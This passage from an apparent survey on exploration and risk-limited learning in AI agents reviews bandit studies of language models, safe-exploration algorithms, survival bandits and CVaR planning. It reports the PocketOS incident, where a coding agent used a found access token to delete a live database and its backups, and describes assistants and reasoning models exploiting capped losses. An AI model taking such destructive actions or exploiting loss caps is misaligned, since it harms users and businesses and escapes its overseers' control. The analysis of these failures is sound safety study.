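Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, make such a comparison. An agent has to pass 50 simple arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. Helper A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and helper B with probability 0.5, but the agent doesn't know this. Before each choice it sees how often it has asked each helper and how often they were right, along with a reminder that a helper with few attempts may be underexplored. Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times each with GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison they used UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm of the upper-confidence-bound kind. At round t it chooses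 the helper with the highest value of

success rate + √(ln t / number of times asked)

UCB1 kept using both helpers but chose A more often. The language models typically settled on one helper within the first few rounds and kept using it, and in many runs that helper was B.

The contrast is less important than it looks. If the records matched the true success rates, UCB1 would send about 31 of the 50 questions to A and lose 1.9 correct answers compared with always asking A. An agent that picked a helper at random and never switched would lose 2.5 on average. The task is also too short for any agent to solve reliably. An agent that asked each helper 25 questions and then chose the one with the better record would still choose B about 24% of the time. UCB1 is not Bayes-optimal. Choi and colleagues did not compute a Bayes-optimal policy, but one would probably also settle on one helper in many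 runs, even if not as quickly.

Their other tests found a more serious failure: when one helper succeeded 60% of the time and the other 40%, Qwen2.5-7B ended up relying on the worse one in 50% of runs, as often as if it had picked one at random and never reconsidered. UCB1 never ended up relying on the worse helper. Qwen's rate fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB1 formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores. The model could not reliably calculate an exploration bonus itself, though it could act on one it was given.

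Qwen also often gave nearly all the questions to a helper with a success rate of 0.1 when the other's was 0.5. Comparing raw percentages can lead to this mistake. Suppose the better helper got its only question wrong, while the worse one got 5 out of 50 right. An agent that compares raw percentages sees 0% and 10%, and stays with the worse helper. An agent that starts with a uniform prior expects a success rate of 33% from the better helper and 11.5% from the worse one, so it switches.

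In a larger experiment, ten agents worked on questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Each agent held one passage, and only two of the ten were relevant. The relevant passages moved from agent to agent between questions, so always choosing the same partner did not help. Agents that chose their partners by their own judgement did worse than agents that chose at random. Random choice is a very low standard, so this is clear evidence of a fault in how the agents chose.

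A better-known result from the same paper is harder to interpret. In a group of four models answering graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. GPT-5 clearly didn't explore, but the other two models were also small, and Qwen may have been the best partner available.

### Labels that take the place of exploration

Unlike a standard bandit algorithm, a language model also brings expectations to a task. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a bandit problem whose three arms always paid 75, 50 and 25. The arms' labels were either random strings such as "f4tjo5" or words that suggested a ranking, such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading condition, the arm called "Highest" paid 25 and the arm called "Lowest" paid 75.

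The table shows the regret in the farm version, averaged over ten runs. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best arm, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Agent | Random labels | Correct ranking | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB1 (ignores labels) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

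Qwen and Gemini matched UCB1 when the labels were random. When the labels were meaningful, Qwen and OLMo mostly followed them and hardly explored. Meaningful labels did not sway Gemini in this version of the task, but they did in a version about recommending clothes to customers, where labels that drew on general knowledge lowered its regret to 0.07 when accurate and raised it to 0.56 when misleading.

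Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the labels as a departure from rational behaviour. That seems too strict, since labels usually carry information, and an agent that trusts them can be Bayes-optimal given its prior. If it tries "Highest" and receives 25, it cannot learn from that reward that another arm yields 75. Fudenberg and He's agent similarly stayed on the worse arm because every reward it saw fitted what it already believed. Qwen's trust in the labels would even be worthwhile on average if fewer than about 18% of rankings were reversed, because it avoids the loss from trying bad arms. The danger is that the agent does not check the labels. With fixed payoffs, trying each arm once would reveal the best one, and in a long game this would sacrifice very little reward.

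The models' response to negative rewards is harder to defend. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, so the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. This left the differences between the arms unchanged, but the models explored much more. In a separate test, Qwen and OLMo became far more likely to switch after the first choice once its reward fell below zero. They seem to respond to whether a reward looks good or bad in ordinary language, and so stick with the first option that gives a positive number.

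Prompts can change this behaviour. A warning that labels might mislead slightly increased exploration, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a great deal. Both prompts usually lowered regret when the labels were misleading but raised it when they were accurate. The effects varied widely in size between models and tasks, and ten runs per condition are too few to measure them precisely.

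### Signs of settling inside the model

An agent's choices show that it has settled, but only after it has done so. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for earlier signs in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. Their agent, based on Llama-3.1-70B, answered 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each by searching for documents and reasoning about what it found. They recorded the hidden state at the fourth step of each run and measured how similar the states were across the ten runs of each question.

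On questions where the runs' hidden states were more alike at step four, the runs later varied less in length. The correlation was −0.35, so this similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. Much of the link arises because runs that had found the same documents had similar hidden states and went on to behave similarly. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variation better, with a correlation of −0.63, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. The link was also absent on hard questions.

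Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show that any agent committed too soon, as Mehta and Datta acknowledge. That would require knowing whether another search would have improved the answer, and the study has no benchmark for this. The study compares questions that the agent usually answered correctly with 21 on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The hidden states were about equally similar in both groups. Even this comparison is shaky, because some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. Accuracy was 70% under strict text matching and 92% in a later experiment with more lenient scoring.

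In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta told the agent partway through to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less in length than with a neutral instruction of the same size, but accuracy did not improve. A monitor that compares hidden states might help decide which questions need more runs or a human check. It would be a mistake to treat agreement between runs as a sign that the agent is right.

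### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that one command to the cloud provider, Railway, had erased the database and all the backups stored at the same level in nine seconds. Leib (2026) reported for ABC in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that Crane and Railway later confirmed the data was back.

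According to Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. The agent presumably thought the volume was part of the test system, and evidently did not learn otherwise before deleting it.

Afterwards the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. This is poor evidence about why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of any action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* similarly advises caution about the details, since some of them come from the chatbot itself.

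No study has calculated the best policy for this situation, but the earlier rule about inspecting a lever gives a rough standard. If checking the volume's contents would have taken a minute, the check was worth making to avoid a 30-hour disruption as long as the chance of a mistake was above 1 in 1,800. The threshold would be even lower if the data might have been lost for good. Few engineers would be that sure about an unfamiliar storage volume. The check was also safe and would have changed the decision, so skipping it was an error on almost any reasonable prior.

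The agent's permissions made this error much more damaging. According to The Verge, the agent used an access token it had found, and the company had not realised that the token allowed such deletions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more of the blame on PocketOS for running the agent against live infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* stresses Railway's part, since its system wiped the backups along with the database. If the token had been limited to the staging environment, the agent's command would have been refused despite the same mistaken belief, and if the backups had been stored elsewhere, restoring the data would have taken a few hours.

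This incident shows that whether an error is reversible can depend on facts the agent doesn't know. The data came back only because Railway could recover it, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the agent had reason to count on that when it issued the command. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

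## Limits on the risk of ruin

Restricting an agent's permissions, as PocketOS could have done, works only if someone knows beforehand which actions are dangerous. When nobody knows, a designer can still limit how much risk the agent takes, as estimated by the agent itself, as a drawdown limit does for a Kelly bettor. A designer can also give the agent a budget and end its run when the budget reaches zero. This often makes the agent careful, but can make it reckless near the end of a task.

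### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. Suppose a rover leaves its base to explore, and someone recalls it at a random moment. Its outward policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

average over environments of P(the rover gets home | environment, outward policy, return policy) ≥ δ

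The average weights each environment by how likely the rover thinks it is. Among the policies that pass this test, the rover follows the one with which it expects to explore the most. A designer can rarely set δ to 1, because most machines have a small chance of breaking whatever they do.

Simpler definitions fail. A list of safe places is not enough, because a place may be safe to pass through once but not repeatedly. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough either if the rover can't tell which of two routes it is. Planning with the average environment also fails. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or always jammed, with equal probability. In the average environment, the door opens on half of all attempts, so repeated attempts would eventually get the rover through, but its real chance of getting through is 50%.

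Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is no known method that is fast in every case. Their approximation uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. If the door is open with probability p, the penalty for each attempt is 2p(1 − p). The estimated chance v of getting home by trying repeatedly then satisfies

v = p + (1 − p)v − 2p(1 − p)

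which gives v = 2p − 1. The true chance is p, so the approximation doubles the probability of failure. In general it can overstate the risk but never understates it, provided the rover's beliefs are right. The planner first finds the best return policy from every position, then the best outward policy that meets the stricter limit.

In one test, an agent on a grid could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. A tempting move had an 80% chance of being reversible. The agent made the move only when the required chance of return was 60% or less, as the formula predicts.

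A larger test simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a real height map of Mars covering 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
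| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no limit soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest limit more than doubled the amount learned. Relaxing the limit from 98% to 70% increased the amount learned almost fivefold. A 98% limit based on the average environment did as badly as no limit. These results come from a single stretch of terrain, and the gaps would probably differ in size elsewhere.

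The guarantee is also weaker than it looks over a long expedition, because the algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as home. Each plan therefore gets a new allowance of risk. A rover that used its full 2% 35 times would have about an even chance of passing a point of no return.

### Optimism about learning, pessimism about safety

The Mars rover knows which slopes it can climb and has to learn only the terrain. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to learn how its own actions affect its movement. The agent acts in episodes and seeks high reward while keeping its expected total cost in each episode below a limit. For instance, a robot might incur a cost of 1 for every collision.

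After each episode, ActSafe works out which models of the robot's movement are still plausible. It permits a policy only if the expected cost stays within the limit under the worst of these models. Suppose the limit is 5 and the plausible models put a policy's expected cost between 1 and 7. ActSafe rejects the policy, even though the middle estimate is 4. If data from safer policies later narrows the range to between 2 and 4.5, ActSafe permits the policy.

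ActSafe first chooses the permitted policies that lead to the situations its model is most uncertain about. It scores each policy optimistically, using the plausible model under which the policy would encounter the most uncertainty. After a set number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data it needs to show that a better policy is safe.

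The guarantee requires at least one policy the designer already knows is safe. It also assumes that the robot's movement is smooth enough to model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Under these and some technical assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe meets the cost limit in every episode. After enough episodes, it also comes close to the best policy it can reach by expanding the safe set step by step. It may never reach a better policy if confirming that policy's safety would require trying something it cannot permit. The bound on how long this takes is very loose. It contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that factor by 64.

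The limit applies to expected cost, so a policy with a 1% chance of a crash that costs 100 counts the same as one that always costs 1. A designer who wants to prevent crashes has to assign them a high enough cost. The agent also starts each episode afresh, which a wrecked robot could not do.

On two simulated control tasks, ActSafe stayed within the safety limits during ten episodes of exploration, while a version without pessimism broke them. ActSafe's final reward was lower than that version's. For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used their disagreement as the margin of error. This version broke the limit much less than three rival algorithms and received slightly less reward than the best of them. On harder tasks that gave reward only for reaching a goal, it received far more than a version that pursued reward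 from the start.

The camera experiments began with 200,000 steps of data collection, under 5% of the total, during which safety did not count. As and colleagues compare this phase to practice under supervision. If mistakes are irreversible, however, the practice has to happen in a simulator or under close control, and the agent's later safety depends on how well the practice resembles the real task.

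### When the limit is too strict

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when a risk limit does not suit the agent's prior. The agent estimates the probability that an action will lead to an unsafe state within the next few steps, adds a margin for its own uncertainty, and may take the action only if the total is below a set limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

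The test was a slippery bridge on a grid of 400 squares. The agent could stay put or move in four directions, and each action had a 4% chance of going wrong, or 1% for each unintended direction. The agent began with one of three priors. Under the uninformative prior, it thought every result of an action equally likely, which meant a 20% chance of slipping in any given direction. The weak prior put this at 6.25% and the accurate one at 1%. The table gives averages over ten agents. (In the remaining episodes, the agent ran out of time.)

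| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Entered an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| Standard learner, no limit | none | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

With an uninformative prior, the strict limit made the agent less useful and less safe. The agent crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in its first 500 episodes and entered an unsafe state in 28% of all episodes, compared with 11% under the looser limit.

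The agent got into this position through its own caution. Next to a hazard, every action seemed to carry a 20% risk, so none met the 1% limit and the agent chose at random. If it stayed put and nothing happened, its estimated risk for staying fell to about 17% while the other actions remained at 20%, so it stayed again. In one run the agent stood on the same square until it slipped off. It would have needed 95 successful trials of another action to bring that action's estimated risk down to 1%, but it never tried one. Mitta and colleagues prove that the risk estimates converge to the truth if the agent keeps trying every action, but a strict limit can prevent the agent from doing so.

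They regard the agent's refusal to test apparently dangerous actions as intended behavior, since any guarantee of safety means leaving some places unexplored. That is fair, but how much the agent loses depends heavily on the prior. When they added diagonal moves, the agent with the weak prior crossed only 18 times in 500 episodes under a 1% limit, compared with 445 times under a 33% limit.

An agent with accurate beliefs still needs a strict limit. With a limit of 1%, the agent with the accurate prior entered unsafe states more often than the one with the weak prior. It correctly judged the squares beside a hazard to be within the limit and walked on them, and these small risks added up. Tightening its limit to 0.33% nearly eliminated the accidents and slightly increased the number of crossings.

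If the agent can test an action safely, a strict limit does much less harm. The Bayes-adaptive agent with a discount factor of 0.99 assigned a 10% chance to its lever being a trap, and would spend at most 11 steps on a perfect inspection. Under a 5% limit on the risk of a trap, it is not allowed to pull the lever without inspecting it first. Its alternative is to give up the lever, so an inspection of any length is worthwhile. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover can similarly check the height of nearby ground before driving onto it.

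### Bandits that can go broke

In the standard bandit problem, the agent can't be ruined, because pulling a bad arm only wastes time. *Open Problem: Risk of Ruin in Multiarmed Bandits* (Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues, 2019) introduced the survival bandit, in which the agent starts with a budget that each pull raises or lowers. If the budget runs out, the agent has to stop. In a drug trial, the budget might represent how much harm an ethics committee will accept before it ends the trial.

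Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, prove that for any policy, there is a set of arms with which another policy would earn more, by an amount proportional to the length of the game. This is because the first few pulls can ruin the agent before it has learned anything, and ruin forfeits all later rewards. Riou and colleagues therefore look for a Pareto-optimal policy, which no other policy can outperform with some sets of arms without doing worse with others.

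Suppose each play of an arm adds 1 to an agent's budget with probability p, subtracts 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If p is larger than q, an agent that starts with a budget of B and plays only this arm eventually goes broke with probability (q/p)^B. An agent that does not know which arms are good can divide its budget among them and drop each arm when its share runs out. It goes broke only if every share runs out, so its probability of ruin is the product of the probabilities that each share does. Riou and colleagues prove that any policy with a lower probability of ruin than this for some sets of arms has a higher one for others.

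Their experiment used a budget of 9 and three arms:

| Arm | Chance of +1 | Chance of −1 | Average reward | Chance of ruin if played alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 13% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| C | 40% | 60% | −0.20 | certain |

An agent that knew the arms would start with B, the safest, and switch to A when the budget was large. An agent that didn't know them could give each arm a share of 3, and its probability of ruin would be 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%. Most of this risk comes from not knowing the arms.

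But an agent that divides its budget may permanently drop a good arm after a short run of bad luck. The policy that Riou and colleagues recommend starts the same way, but whenever the agent's wealth passes a new threshold, it brings back all the arms with larger shares. They prove that a version tuned to the length of the game is Pareto-optimal when each pull gains 1, loses 1 or changes nothing. In 200 simulated games of up to 20,000 rounds, it went broke 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% for a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm and 30% for a form of Thompson sampling.

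This reverses the usual advice to explore early. An agent with a small budget should start with whatever seems to be working and explore more widely once its budget is large enough to cover the losses.

### An assistant with one answer left

An agent may also work for someone who bears losses that the agent does not. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant knows all the probabilities and can respond in three ways.

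| Response | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But suppose the assistant has a budget of 10 and one response left. It can lose no more than its budget, so a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both count as 10. The extremely detailed answer now looks best because it goes wrong half as often, so the assistant chooses it, even though it is the only response that could cause the user a loss of 100. The assistant would make the same choice with any budget below 50. Economists call such a cap limited liability, after the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

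### When the threat of termination works

An agent that runs out of budget can earn no further rewards, so it has more reason to avoid running out when more future rewards are at stake. Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player starts with $1. In each round, the player can flip a silver coin that always pays $1 or a gold coin that is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ends if the player runs out of money.

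Suppose the game lasts T rounds. Choosing silver in every round leaves the player with 1 + T dollars. Choosing gold in the first round and silver thereafter leaves 10 + T dollars half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of (10 + T)/2. This average is higher than the silver plan's total only if the game lasts fewer than eight rounds. With three rounds, the best possible plan also starts with gold and leaves the player with $6.88 on average, compared with $4 from silver alone. If someone else has to pay the player's debts, that same plan is worth an average of only $1.25 to the two of them together.

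Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. An agent with a small budget tends to favour survival if it has many steps left, and to ignore the size of possible losses if it has few. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest expected reward, since nothing it does can end the run.

The assistant becomes careful only when its horizon is long. With a budget of 10, asking for more detail gives up about 8 points now to avoid a 5% chance of ending the conversation. That makes sense only if the rest of the conversation is worth roughly 160 points, or about 23 more answers at 7 points each. In practice the threshold is higher, because a successful answer also makes later ones safer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the assistant stopped taking the risk at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. This caution also has a downside,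 since a user who wanted an answer worth 7 points gets a request for more detail worth 1.

They also gave the coin game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. With three rounds and plenty of time to think, the three reasoning models chose gold and the other two chose silver. The reasoning models switched to silver when told to answer quickly, and every model chose silver when the game had ten rounds. The test was informal, but gold is the correct choice for three rounds if the player's debts don't count. An agent that reasons better may therefore exploit a cap on its losses more.

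### Removing the incentive to gamble

A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the loss from the extremely detailed answer rose from 100 to 1,000, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still count that loss as 10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that rewarding an alternative can work if it shares no outcomes with the risky action. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral reaction leads the assistant to ask for more detail. This prevents the disaster, but the assistant no longer answers the question. The designer cannot easily promote the moderate answer instead. A dissatisfied user is the only outcome it doesn't share with the extremely detailed answer, so the bonus would have to reward dissatisfaction.

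The designer can also have the agent plan as if it had more steps left. The number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value the agent expects from the future, divided by how much the safer action improves its chance of survival. If two actions differ only slightly in risk, the agent has to plan very far ahead, which takes more computation and can make it too cautious elsewhere.

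A designer who controls how the agent's score is calculated can more simply count the whole loss, even when it exceeds the budget. The assistant would then compare 1, 7 and 4.5, and choose the moderate answer on every turn, including the last. For this, the designer must know how large the loss could be. A later case covers when an agent should abstain if losses have no upper bound.

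## Planning for the worst outcomes instead of the average

A limit on risk rules out some plans, and the agent chooses among the rest by their average results. A designer can instead have the agent maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome over a chosen worst share α of cases, for example the worst 10%. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst outcome the agent considers possible.

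### From refusal to acceptance

At a discount factor of 0.99, the untried lever is worth 0 points with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise, and the safe option is worth 50. If α is 0.1 or less, the worst share contains only traps, so pulling is worth 0. If α is larger, traps make up 0.1 of that share and good levers the remaining α − 0.1, so pulling is worth

100(α − 0.1)/α

This reaches 50 when α is 0.2. An agent with a smaller α does not pull the lever, and one with a larger α does. The last column of the table gives the longest perfect inspection the agent would make before deciding whether to pull it.

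| Worst share α | Value of pulling | Choice without inspecting | Longest inspection worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Pulls | 11 steps |
| 0.5 | 80 | Pulls | 28 steps |
| 0.3 | 66.7 | Pulls | 68 steps |
| 0.2 | 50 | Indifferent | Any length |
| 0.15 | 33.3 | Refuses | Any length |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | Refuses | No reason to inspect |

As the agent becomes more cautious, it is at first more willing to inspect. But when α is 0.1 or less, it considers only cases in which the lever is a trap. It would then choose the safe option and get 50 points whether or not it inspected. If inspecting lost it any points, the agent would skip it, so too much caution can stop even harmless exploration.

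CVaR also takes account of how much is at stake, which a cap on the probability of ruin does not. If the safe option were worth only 20, the agent with α = 0.15 would pull. If the trap took away 1,000 points, pulling would be worth −120 to the agent with α = 0.5, and it would refuse. A cruder measure, value at risk, looks only at the outcome on the edge of the worst share. For the same agent that outcome is 100 however bad the trap is, a weakness that Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. (The next case covers another way to make an agent risk-averse, a utility function that flattens as wealth grows.)

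### Ignorance and bad luck

CVaR can also be defined as the lowest average result an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities, if the adversary may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of a trap from 10% to 50%, which makes the lever worth 50.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total reward in a BAMDP. That total can be low because the environment is bad or because the agent is unlucky in a good one. In the paper's example, an automated taxi does not know each morning how heavy the traffic is, and red lights can delay it even when it does know.

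A planner that guards only against uncertainty about which environment it is in still averages over the random outcomes within each environment. It would treat a lever known to fail one time in ten as a guaranteed 90 points, and pull it at every α. Rigter and colleagues prove that the adversary can use its budget on both kinds of uncertainty. At α = 0.1, the product of the two increases must not exceed ten, so the adversary can, for example, double the probability of a bad environment and multiply the probability of a bad run within it by five.

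The RA-BAMCP algorithm finds a good policy by treating the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary. After each of the agent's actions, the adversary changes the probabilities of the next states, and the game keeps track of how much of the adversary's budget remains. RA-BAMCP extends the BAMCP planner's tree of simulated histories with a layer for the adversary's moves. Since there are infinitely many possible moves, it adds them a few at a time, using a statistical model to predict which will hurt the agent most. It cannot use BAMCP's shortcut of drawing one environment per simulation, so it has to compute the posterior at every point in the tree, which restricts it to simple priors.

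Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) show in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the game can overstate the CVaR an agent can achieve. In their example, a coin toss gives the agent either 10 points or a choice between 0 points and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 50. At α = 0.5, choosing 0 has a CVaR of 0 and gambling has a CVaR of −14, but the game's value is 4. This value is too high because the agent in the game can see how much budget the adversary has left and gamble when there is little. In reality there is no adversary to observe, so the agent can't use this strategy.

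Hau and colleagues say this refutes the optimality claimed for RA-BAMCP, among other methods. The proof about the two kinds of uncertainty still stands, because it concerns the value of a fixed policy. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) show that such a game can overstate a policy's CVaR but never understate it, so its errors make policies look safer than they are. They recommend training an agent for one chosen α, since in some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every α.

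### Betting and driving

Rigter and colleagues tested RA-BAMCP on two tasks and measured the agents' actual results, so the flaw does not affect their figures. In the first task, an agent started with 10 units of money and could bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, winning or losing the amount it bet. Under its prior, it had a 91% chance of winning the first bet, but the true chance of winning was probably either very high or very low. In the second task, a car crossed a town with four types of road and had to learn the speed of each. It earned 80 points for arriving, minus its travel time. The table gives averages over all 2,000 runs and over the worst runs.

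| Agent plans for | Betting: all runs | Worst 20% | Worst 3% | Driving: all runs | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| The worst 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| The worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

Planning for the worst 20% of outcomes lowered the car's average by 12 points and raised its average in the worst 20% of runs by 6. The bettor's overall average fell by about as much, but its average in the worst 20% of runs rose by only 3, roughly twice the statistical error. The bettor still lost all its money in at least 3% of runs, because a good average over the worst 20% can include some runs that lose everything.

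The bettor that planned for the worst 3% of outcomes almost never bet. A first bet loses 9% of the time, so the worst 3% of outcomes are all losses. Even a stake of 1, which would have revealed a lot about the game, therefore looked like a certain loss. The bettor avoided ruin but gave up all the profit from a game that strongly favoured it.

### Caution that fades with data

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR only to the agent's uncertainty about its environment. At each step, their agent calculates an action's average result in each possible environment, then plans for the worst share of those environments. They prove that the gap between this cautious estimate and a policy's true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. For example, if an agent estimates the mean of a reward whose standard deviation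 is 1 and plans for the worst 20%, its caution lowers the estimate by about 0.14 after 100 observations and 0.014 after 10,000. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) takes the same approach with a quantile instead of CVaR.

Wang and Zhou's agent draws several environments from its posterior and values each action by the worst of them. To plan for the worst 10%, it draws ten. With a single draw, the method reduces to Thompson sampling. In a bandit test with ten arms, planning for the worst half or the worst fifth led to less regret than Thompson sampling. Planning for the worst 10% did best around round 50,000 but had the highest regret by round 200,000.

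They also tested the agent on a frozen lake with holes in the ice, where it did not know how hard it was to climb out of a hole. When each attempt to climb out had a 10% chance of success, planning for the worst 1% of outcomes worked best of the four levels they tried. When the chance was 80%, planning for the worst 20% worked best, because falling in did little harm and let the agent learn how easy it was to escape. The right α therefore depends on how dangerous the environment is, which the agent doesn't know at the start.

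None of the holes was a true trap. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average regret over the worst share of cases under the least favourable prior, but this bound too is for tasks that restart after each episode. Wang and Zhou's result on fading caution also requires a steady supply of data about the actions in question, and an agent that refuses to pull a lever never gets that data.

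### Timid and brave mice

Animals may do something similar. Akiti and colleagues put an unfamiliar object in an arena that their mice already knew. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) fitted a BAMDP with a CVaR objective to the behaviour of 26 of these mice. All of them first approached the object cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice later approached confidently, with their tails exposed, and visited less once the novelty had worn off. Five intermediate mice also became confident but kept up their visits, and nine timid ones never became confident.

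In the model, a mouse leaves a safe nest to visit the object for two, three or four steps. It imagines a predator that is more likely to detect it the longer the visit lasts. A confident approach satisfies more of the mouse's curiosity but makes escape less likely. No predator ever comes, so every visit reassures the mouse.

In the model, timid mice have a smaller α than brave ones and a stronger, less flexible belief that long visits are dangerous. The groups' beliefs about the shortest visits differed less, with an average estimated chance of detection of 28% for timid mice and 22% for brave ones. Timid mice kept their visits short, so they learned little about longer ones, and they lost interest in the object before they lost their fear. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. Their model predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, but the experiment ended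 too early to show whether this happens.

The model has nine adjustable parameters for each mouse, so its good fit is only weak evidence that mice plan this way. Akiti and colleagues explain the same behaviour without planning. In their account, mice learn to predict threat, and these predictions start at different levels in different animals.

### A pessimistic belief or a cautious attitude

Shen and Dayan could not tell whether a timid mouse expected more danger or gave more weight to bad outcomes, because both can lower an action's value by the same amount. Planning for the worst fraction α of outcomes multiplies the probability of a trap by 1/α, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that plans for the worst 20% of outcomes and puts the chance of a trap at 6% therefore values the lever at 70 points. An agent that plans for the average and puts the chance at 30% gives it the same value.

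In the fits to the mice, a smaller α could compensate for a more optimistic prior. When Shen and Dayan simulated mice with known parameters and fitted the model to them, its average estimates of α were worse than guessing the mean for every mouse. The model fitted the behaviour equally well when every mouse planned for the average and only the priors differed. Differences in α alone could not explain the behaviour, because the mice also differed in how quickly danger seemed to grow with the length of a visit.

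A separate group of mice met a familiar object in an arena where they had not seen it before. In the model, α was larger for the brave mice in this group than for brave mice that met an unfamiliar object. If α measured a stable trait, it should not depend on the object, so some of what the model represents as attitude may be belief.

The difference matters to a designer once the agent has learned more. Suppose two agents refuse to pull a lever, one because it puts the chance of a trap at 60% and the other because it plans for the worst 15% of outcomes. Both then learn that exactly one in ten of these levers is a trap, but they can't tell which. The first agent starts pulling levers, while the second still refuses. A short trial in which both behave cautiously would not show the designer which will stay cautious.

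### Plans the agent later abandons

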